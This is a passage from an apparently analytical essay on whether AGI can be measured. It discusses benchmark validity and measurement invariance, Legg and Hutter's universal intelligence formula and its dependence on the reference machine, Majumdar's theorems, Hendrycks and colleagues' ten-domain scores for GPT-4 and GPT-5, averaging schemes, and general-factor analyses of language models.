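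These results concern personality rather than capability, so they show only that invariance can fail. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which studies models that imitate human respondents, advises researchers to test for invariance before treating the models' scores and the humans' scores as the same measure. A company does not need invariance to claim that its system completes more of a stated set of tasks than people do, because anyone can count the completed tasks. Invariance becomes necessary when the company infers a hidden ability from that count and then uses that ability to predict success at untested tasks.

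### A reasoning test that measures something else

In this example with invented numbers, a team writes a multiple-choice reasoning test and gives it to 50 models, along with three other tests. The table shows how strongly scores on each of the other tests correlate with scores on the new one, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Compared with the new multiple-choice reasoning test | Correlation |
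|---|---|
| The same test, repeated a week later | 0.95 |
| Reasoning problems with written answers | 0.45 |
| Multiple-choice history quiz | 0.85 |
| History quiz with written answers | 0.40 |

The repeat shows that the test is reliable. But its convergent validity is weak, because it shares only about 20% of its variance (0.45 squared) with the other reasoning test. Its discriminant validity is worse, because it shares about 72% with a history quiz.

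The last row counts against the idea that reasoning and history scores go together because strong models are good at everything. If general ability explained the 0.85, scores on the new test should also correlate with scores on the history quiz with written answers, and they barely do. The two tests whose scores do correlate share only the multiple-choice format, so models that do well on them are probably good at taking multiple-choice tests, for instance by ruling out options that sound wrong. Without the last row, the team could have mistaken this skill for general intelligence.

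### What the word "general" adds

A test of general capability needs a sample of every kind of task, and nobody has a list of those. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that this rules out such a test, because general intelligence is general and benchmarks are specific. But a sample is always more specific than the thing it represents. Pollsters can question 1,000 people and estimate how millions will vote to within about three percentage points, because they pick those people at random from a population they can describe.

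No one has yet specified the population of tasks that a test of AGI should sample. Wallach and colleagues say that researchers should first specify the population, then decide how to sample it, and base both choices on their reasons for measuring. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) explains why this is so hard for general ability. Benchmarks were first developed for practical jobs such as speech recognition, where researchers could compare the test with the job itself, but "general language understanding" has no corresponding job. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) similarly points out that people use language models for far more kinds of task than any fixed benchmark could represent.

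Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until it states a family of tasks, their weights, how to score them, what resources the system may use and what score is high enough. Changing only the weights can reverse a result. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. Suppose one model gets 90% in law and 50% in chemistry, and another gets 80% in law and 90% in chemistry. The first model wins by 84% to 81% if every question counts equally, but loses by 70% to 85% if the two subjects count equally. Neither average is wrong, but evaluators have to justify the one they use.

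Researchers could draw tasks from the work people do for pay, from the mental abilities psychologists have identified, or from all the problems that a computer could pose. Each choice gives "general" a different meaning, and an honest claim would have to specify which one applies, as in "general across office work". Researchers can then sample tasks at random, or divide them into kinds and sample from each kind. They should also report the weak spots. Many AI systems have a jagged profile, meaning that they far exceed people at some tasks and fail others that people find easy. An average score can hide these failures, but a requirement such as "at least 70% on 95% of the kinds of task" would expose them.

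### How current benchmarks compare

Bean and colleagues carried out the largest review of how benchmark authors handle these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, an AI model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. The reviewers then recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its conclusions:

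| What the authors did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence or an argument for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used random sampling for at least some tasks | 17.1% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% drew all their questions from whatever datasets were at hand, and another 27.0% drew some of their questions that way. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

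This review shows that in most of the papers it covers, readers can't tell whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would produce. Branford and Kraft also conclude from it that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes further than the data, because a benchmark can be sound even if its authors never argued for its validity. The reviewers also had to make judgment calls, and when two of them coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale like kappa. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

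*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) tested benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety. The study dropped four for saturation, meaning the best models scored too close together to separate, and four more because the rankings depended on how models formatted their answers. One of the benchmarks dropped for formatting required a single-word reply, although 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a two-word route such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52 of those questions.

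Desai and colleagues compared how the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently, and correlations among tests of refusal, safety detection and bias were frequently near zero or negative. Capability benchmarks agreed with each other, but, except for summarization, they agreed about as well across concepts as within them. For example, a reasoning benchmark resembled a knowledge benchmark about as much as it resembled another reasoning benchmark.

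The team then asked whether concept or scoring method better explained which benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests produced similar rankings. Sharing a scoring format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When the team grouped the benchmarks only by whether they used an AI judge, the effect of the concept disappeared. These results show the problem from the invented example in real data.

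They also found that BBQ, often the only test of social bias that companies report when they release a model, seems to measure the wrong thing. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly.

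These methods do not find problems with every test. They clearly separated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests from tests of whether it refuses harmless ones, as the tests' designers intended.

Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks may rise together because models have something like one general ability, or because developers improve everything at once by making models larger and the benchmarks resemble each other. Desai and colleagues did not isolate a general factor, so we cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Either way, another similar benchmark would add little evidence of breadth. If AGI is defined as a list of separate requirements, those requirements might not need to correlate at all. Doctors add up ratings of five signs to get a newborn's Apgar score, and those signs need not correlate either.

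Reliability has had less attention, especially for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Three AI models coded the same papers independently, and their agreement with Caban on this point was high (0.834). Caban also estimated that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable, incomplete or missing measure, but this is much less certain. The four raters' agreement on that judgment was only 0.549, below the minimum of 0.67 that Caban recommends for exploratory work. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different faults, so neither figure describes the whole field.

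Some of the 26 papers graded with a fixed rule, such as running a program's tests, so there was no second grader to disagree. Such a rule needs to give the verdict that a careful person would. In one study that Caban cites, two people agreed with each other at 0.835, but a grader that matched strings of text agreed with them at only 0.049, and the best AI judge at 0.567. In another study, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in a popular benchmark.

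### A checklist, and a comparison with psychology

A test that could support a claim of AGI would have to meet roughly these conditions:

1. Its authors state their definition, what it leaves out and which people they compare the system with.
2. They describe the population of tasks and the resources allowed, and they sample tasks by a rule that others can repeat.
3. They keep the tasks out of the system's training data.
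4. They show that scores agree with other measures of the same construct, do not merely follow the test format, and predict performance outside the test.
5. They repeat the runs, check the graders against careful people, and publish margins of error and the individual answers.
6. If they infer a human-like ability from the scores, they test for measurement invariance.
7. They fix the weights and the passing threshold before anyone knows the result.

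The last condition, setting the threshold before the test, protects both sides. Otherwise, a company could put it just below its own system's score, and a skeptic could put it just above. Sühr and colleagues borrow a phrase from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted tests to put a theory in "grave danger". A claim faces no such danger if the threshold is chosen after the score is known. The test also needs a rule for the margin of error. If the threshold is 80% and a system scores 81%, give or take three points, the test has not settled whether the system meets the threshold.

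In some respects, this is more than psychologists require of tests of human intelligence. They don't sample from every possible mental task, and no threshold separates generally intelligent people from the rest. They rarely need either, because an intelligence test compares a person with other people. They can also be almost certain that someone who does well on puzzles can follow a conversation and remember what happened this morning, but a machine with uneven abilities might not be able to. Saying that a machine has reached AGI is a yes-or-no claim about a very unfamiliar test-taker, so it needs the extra evidence. A company that claimed only that its new model was more general than its last one would not need the threshold.

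The checklist does not require agreement on what intelligence is, and psychologists don't agree on that either. Researchers who test AI have fewer subjects to learn from. Desai and colleagues' 53 models came from only 31 families, while psychologists can calibrate a test on thousands of unrelated people. But a researcher can give one model the same test a thousand times, and the model won't remember the questions unless someone stores its answers.

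## Can general intelligence be defined mathematically and then measured?

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for general intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part of it mathematically. The formula specifies which tasks to include and how much weight to give each, which tests of general capability usually leave open.

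### One score for every possible environment

Legg and Hutter borrowed their framework from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program, takes actions in an environment, which returns observations and a numerical reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins in each round, and the agent earns a dollar for guessing how many land heads. The agent should always guess one if the coins are fair, but a good learner will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

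The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, including its rule for giving rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on an idealized computer called the reference machine.
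- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results for all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the sum, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

Simple environments count for more partly because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter also want to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would call that the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging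 decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The IQ example doesn't settle the matter, because people who write such questions deliberately choose simple patterns.

The formula ranks some familiar machines sensibly. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions have paid off, and usually repeats them, would score higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

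### Why nobody can calculate the score

No program can calculate K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those may run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling whether a program will eventually finish.

Legg and Hutter accept this and describe their formula as a definition, not a practical test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is roughly a sequence with no pattern that a program could exploit. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, but statisticians still run useful tests of randomness. Similarly, a tester could try an agent on a sample of environments, or replace K with a computable measure that also counts running time.

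The choice of reference machine is a harder problem, because a better approximation would not solve it. Programming languages differ in what they can express briefly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives the example of Lisp, which handles lists compactly, and Prolog, which suits logical rules. Any reference machine can imitate any other by first reading a translation program, so changing machines changes K by no more than the length of that program. This change is negligible for many purposes, but the formula uses K as an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

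An invented case has only two environments, a list-sorting game and a logic game. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the list game and 0.2 in the logic game. Agent B's is 0.3 in the list game and 0.8 in the logic game. On one reference machine, the list game takes 3 bits to describe and the logic game takes 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. On a second machine, the lengths are reversed.

| Reference machine | Agent A | Agent B |
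|---|---|---|
| Suited to lists | 0.9/8 + 0.2/64 = 0.116 | 0.3/8 + 0.8/64 = 0.050 |
| Suited to logic | 0.9/64 + 0.2/8 = 0.039 | 0.3/64 + 0.8/8 = 0.105 |

The ranking changed even though the agents did not, which could not happen if one agent were better at both games. However, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any agent, someone can construct an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes its rival.

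Leike and Hutter also showed how much the choice of machine can change a score. Suppose that a machine gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which one first move leads to full reward forever and the other to none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. AIXI can score close to zero if it was built for a different machine. Any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as you like under some choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to define, is "entirely subjective".

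Nobody would choose such a machine by accident, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. But they found no satisfactory rule for picking a natural one. One could require that a standard machine be able to imitate it with a short program, but then one would have to decide which machine is standard. The theorems show that the choice of machine can matter enormously, but they don't show that it does among ordinary, simple machines. Legg and Hutter had expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents.

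### Turning the formula into a test

Legg and Veness tried it out by generating environments from random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so sampling at random weighted the environments and they didn't have to calculate K. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They also ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

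Most of the agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected, from random behavior up to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. Test length therefore affected the ranking, and a tester would have to justify that choice too. Small changes to the BF machine made little difference, but Legg and Veness tried no other machine. Agents they already considered more intelligent scored higher, which is reassuring but weak evidence that the test is valid.

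Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had a more ambitious plan. They wanted a test for people, animals and machines of any ability and any speed. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner could stop whenever necessary and still have an estimate, which would improve with more time. They made several changes to Legg and Hutter's scheme:

- The environments have to distinguish between examinees, respond immediately, and be balanced so that random behavior gains nothing on average.
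- A computable measure of complexity replaces K.
- Complex environments count for more than in the original formula.
- The test adapts to the examinee, so it does not waste time on environments that are far too easy or too hard.

The Spanish project anYnt (*Anytime Universal Intelligence*) developed the idea from 2009 to 2011. Its researchers gave the same simplified test to people and to Q-learning, a simple reinforcement-learning program. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), the people did no better than the program, which the researchers did not consider very intelligent. Legg and Veness suspected that the simple random patterns in the test environments suited algorithms better than people.

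The prototype differed considerably from the full test, so its failure doesn't refute the whole idea. But *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* also attributes the failure to the weights themselves, and concludes that a test can work for people and for machines separately without placing both on one scale, which is a failure of measurement invariance. The project's researchers later proposed a distribution of environments that they considered more realistic. Legg and Veness similarly thought that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, and *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that testers can build world knowledge into the complexity measure. Each of these remedies requires someone to decide which real-world tasks matter and how much, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

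### Is AGI undecidable?

Majumdar makes this choice of tasks and weights part of the definition of AGI, and expresses the weights as a probability distribution over the tasks. The tester also fixes the scoring and a resource budget, and a system must then meet nine conditions to count as AGI. The most basic is breadth, which means reaching a set score on randomly drawn tasks with a failure rate of at most δ (delta). The system must also learn new tasks quickly, benefit from earlier ones, combine skills, cope with small changes to tasks, pursue goals, benefit from tools, judge its own confidence accurately and respect constraints.

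Majumdar states six theorems about this definition, all with scores between 0 and 1:

- Relativity: there are cases in which the same system is AGI under one distribution and not under another.
- Fragility: if the system fails at least one task in the family, then for any amount η (eta) larger than δ, some distribution that differs from the original by at most η makes breadth fail. The difference is the largest change in the probability of any set of tasks.
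- Transfer: if a system adapts to n tasks drawn independently, the expected gap between its average score on those tasks and on the whole distribution is at most √(2I/n). I is the amount of information that the adapted system contains about the n tasks.
- No distribution-independent AGI: for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible average over all distributions equals its score on its worst task.
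- Robustness: if a permitted change to the tasks has a nonzero probability of lowering the score by more than the tolerated amount, the system fails the robustness condition.
- Externality: if the system fails at least one task, then any rule for judging AGI from a finite sample will be wrong at least half the time under some distribution.

The relativity and worst-task results are correct and easy to see, because a distribution can put all its weight on one task that the system fails. The others are less of a problem for testing than Majumdar suggests. The fragility theorem covers only shifts larger than δ, not the "arbitrarily small" shifts Majumdar describes. If the limit is 5% and a system fails 1% of tasks, it keeps its breadth under any shift of up to four percentage points. The robustness proof works only if the permitted failure rate is zero. With a 5% allowance, a change that harms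 1% of tasks does not break the condition. The transfer theorem helps testers, since the gap shrinks as the number of tasks grows, provided that I does not grow as fast.

The externality proof compares a distribution in which the system fails no tasks to one in which it fails more than a fraction δ of them, and testers could usually tell the two apart with a large enough sample. The claim is more plausible near the threshold, where no sample of realistic size could distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 5.001%, but every measurement with a cutoff has this difficulty. Testers also usually choose the distribution themselves, so they don't need a rule that works for every distribution.

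Majumdar's seventh theorem states that AGI is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every permitted agent, whether it is AGI from its code. Majumdar fixes the tasks, distribution, scoring and budget, and assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions that a computer can simulate within the budget. The property must also be nontrivial, meaning that some permitted agents are AGI and others are not. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide, for all programs, any nontrivial question about what they compute. Majumdar infers that an AI system could not reliably certify its own generality, or that of an improved successor.

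Even if the proof were sound, it would not rule out measurement. An undecidability theorem excludes only a single method that is right in every case. No program can decide for every program whether it will stop, but anyone can see that a program which prints "hello" and ends will stop. Testers examine one system at a time, run it instead of deducing its behavior from its code, and accept a small risk of error. Suppose that breadth requires success on 90% of tasks and a system completes 960 of 1,000 chosen at random. Its true rate is very probably between about 95% and 97%, so it passes that condition. Similarly, the theorem excludes a universal procedure for self-certification but does not rule out a particular system gathering good evidence about itself.

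The proof also has a gap, because Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget. Majumdar treats an agent that exceeds its budget as a program that never finishes, but a tester can count the steps and stop the agent at the limit. If the list of tasks is finite, the tester could in principle run every task and calculate the answer. With infinitely many tasks, an exact answer may still be impossible, but proving that would take a different argument.

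### Does a formula capture what people mean?

General intelligence can be defined precisely. Legg and Hutter's formula is a precise definition once its reference machine is specified, and so are Majumdar's conditions once all their settings are filled in. People can still reject a precise definition if they think it defines the wrong thing.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges definitions by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for scientists replacing a vague everyday idea with an exact one. The replacement should be similar to the old idea, exact, fruitful for further research and simple. Carnap thought we should ask whether the replacement is satisfactory, since there is no exact original for it to match. It need not be perfectly similar to the old idea. For example, zoologists improved on the everyday idea of a fish by leaving out whales.

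Legg and Hutter's formula does well on simplicity and has led to theorems and working tests, but it does less well on similarity. It doesn't account for how much computing an agent uses, so a program that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table could get a high score. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well an agent performs. In 2007 they also wondered whether people might score lower than some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialized for processing what our senses detect, and the Spanish experiment gave slight evidence that they might.

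Most definitions of AGI use human ability as the standard, so a measure on which people do no better than Q-learning would be hard to accept as a measure of AGI, though someone could instead conclude that people are less generally intelligent than we assume. Chen, who believes the long debate over AI's intelligence "can finally come to an end", prefers another definition, based on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions.

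## Can intelligence tests designed for people measure a machine's general intelligence?

A mathematical definition of intelligence need not refer to people, but it may then rank them oddly. Psychologists have tested people for more than a century, and another approach adapts their tests for machines.

### What psychologists mean by general intelligence

The name AGI echoes the g factor, which goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists summarize such correlations with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could account for them. The largest is g, which typically accounts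 for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

Psychologists disagree about what g is. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the statistic, which is well established, from the theory that a single capacity in the brain causes it. Godfrey Thomson offered a rival explanation in 1916. If every test draws on many small mental processes, any two tests will share some of them, and their scores will correlate even if no single capacity exists. In that case, g would summarize test scores without causing them, as a stock-market index summarizes share prices. The statistic is useful under either explanation because it predicts job performance, education and health.

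"General" here describes a pattern across a population, not a high level of ability. A group of weak AI systems would have a strong general factor if the same systems did better at everything, while a single superhuman system would have none because there would be nothing to compare it with. Ilić and Gignac point out that computer scientists usually use AGI to mean human-level ability. So whether a machine's abilities match a person's is a separate question from whether different abilities are correlated across machines.

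The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges human abilities in three layers. The top layer is g. The middle layer contains broad abilities such as solving unfamiliar problems, knowledge and short-term memory, and the bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow ones. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme, at least implicitly.

### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system that matches the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. Their definition takes its structure from this theory, which one of them, Kevin McGrew, helped to develop. The definition has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system that gets all 100 points counts as AGI. The table gives an example task from each domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

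| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
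| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the center of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

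Each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. Retrieval, for example, gives six points for producing ideas fluently and four for not making things up. Both models got four for fluency and none for accuracy. One accuracy question asks for Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that there was no such campaign. The speed domain has ten one-point tasks, and both models earned points only for reading, writing and arithmetic.

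The most striking result is the zero for storing new memories. At the time of the test, a model's internal settings were fixed after training, so it could not carry what it learned in one conversation into the next. GPT-5 could use a very long text within a single conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness, and argue that it won't work for tasks that build up weeks of context.

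This definition is a list of tasks, not a fixed set of questions. Evaluators judge whether a system can do each task, using the best tests available at the time, and can reword questions in case a developer trained on them. The definition therefore doesn't go out of date as benchmarks do, but its scores are less reliable because two evaluators may award different points. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. In an earlier version of the paper, they gave GPT-5 a total of 58%.

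It is also unclear how a real person would score. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not someone with just a college degree. The sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many college graduates would miss both, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean it was 57% of the way to matching a typical educated adult. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticize earlier attempts to measure AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

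The equal weights do not come from psychological theory, and the total depends on how the theory divides abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, taken from an earlier paper by McGrew, and counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated them as one domain and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 61%.

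Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, a month before industry figures said that AGI had arrived. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better with suitable surrounding software, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025) based a forecast on the profile in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. They expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps and thought only memory storage needed a breakthrough. Khoja later wrote that newer models had increased this confidence, but did not publish those models' scores.

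### What an average conceals

A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would average 90%. If the zero were for memory storage, the system couldn't learn a job over its first few weeks, but judged by its score, it would seem to be nearly AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example and recommend reporting the whole profile of domain scores. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is a reason not to use an average at all.

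Other kinds of mean penalize weaknesses more. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts the result, penalizes weaknesses even more. The table shows how the means change as the tenth score rises and the other nine stay at 100%.

| Score in the tenth domain | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
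|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

The geometric mean also has a flaw: moving from 0% to 1% adds 63 points. The difference between scoring zero and almost zero then matters more than anything else about a system, and no test is accurate enough to tell those two scores apart reliably.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one mean by combining a whole family of them:

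M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. M is the ordinary average when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p is −1. Fourati's measure is the average of M over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58%, the older total that Fourati used, to 24%.

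These lower figures depend partly on an arbitrary replacement for zero scores. Both models have at least one zero, which would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one hundredth instead would give about 39%, and using a much smaller number would bring the mean close to zero. The choice also affects the final 24%.

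Fourati argues that the new scores match other evidence better. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a collection of hard reasoning problems. This is weak support because the two models are compared on different tests, and scores depend on how hard the questions are. The geometric mean is more useful for showing what would raise the score. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, the ordinary average would rise by three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

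Any formula for combining scores across domains depends on an assumption about how abilities work together. An average is suitable when the user can give the system only the tasks it does well. But a worker who has to do every part of a job needs some minimum of each ability, and a stated minimum for each domain would show this more clearly than an average.

### Do AI models have a general factor?

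Psychologists combine a person's scores on many tests into one partly because people's scores on different tests are positively correlated. Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, which left 591. They compared these models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge.

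The correlations were all positive and averaged 0.73, well above the human figure. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors like those in people, but found support for only one, which combined knowledge with reading. Larger models tended to have higher general scores (a correlation of 0.54).

Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. Some benchmarks have thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so their scores contain less random error. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Because none of the tests covered spatial ability, Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning how much a model has learned from its training data.

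An earlier analysis by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), using data on 29 language models and 27 tasks, found three factors rather than one. The number of factors depends on which models and tasks researchers choose. This is also true in research on people, though psychologists have had many more test batteries to compare.

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes as models develop, using published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, which test knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation in scores.

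That combination accounted for 90% of the variation. Much of this could be because later models are better at everything, so Krakauer also removed the trend by release date. The share fell to 77%, still well above what random data would produce. Models released at about the same time therefore differ in something like overall ability, at least on these benchmarks.

Krakauer then divided the models by period, using four benchmarks:

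| Period | Models | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the rise and fall to a change in how companies build models. Until early 2024 they all made similar models larger, which improved every ability together. Then they began to specialize, building some models that write long chains of reasoning and others that use tools such as code interpreters. The share on all five benchmarks fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, each of which had seven models.

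The rise and fall is much less certain than the existence of the factor. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, one combination still accounted for 64% or more of the variation about one time in 20. The 64% for the last period, which comes from only four models, is therefore no evidence of either a general factor or its decline. Krakauer says that the data cannot confirm a second factor. Saturation may also explain the fall. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods, and when models score near the top of a benchmark, chance accounts for more of the differences between them and correlations drop.

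Krakauer also reports that most benchmarks correlate negatively with one another once the general factor is subtracted, and concludes that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces this pattern. All five benchmarks count about equally in the factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. The average correlation among the five remainders therefore has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

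These analyses could reveal little about the weaknesses in GPT-5's profile because they use text benchmarks on which models differ from one another. If every model scores zero at storing memories, those scores cannot correlate with any others, and factor analysis will not detect the gap. Models can therefore show a strong general factor even if they all lack an ability that every healthy person has.

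### Do the scores mean the same thing?

Employers can use a short reasoning test to predict how well applicants will learn a job because people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others. This pattern does not hold for GPT-5, which got full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, a combination that would suggest severe amnesia in a person.

A test can also measure a different ability in a machine than in people, which is a failure of measurement invariance. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test, the examinee chooses the shape that completes a pattern. It measures reasoning in people because nearly everyone who takes it can see the shapes clearly. According to Khoja and Hiscott, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text descriptions rather than images. The image version therefore tested their vision as well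 as their reasoning.

The same weakness can then lower scores in several domains. GPT-5 lost six of the ten points available for vision, three of the four for visual working memory, and some for reasoning, where Khoja and Hiscott suspect that perception is the main obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the domains depend on one another. If better vision would raise several of the ten domain scores at once, those scores are less separate than the profile suggests.

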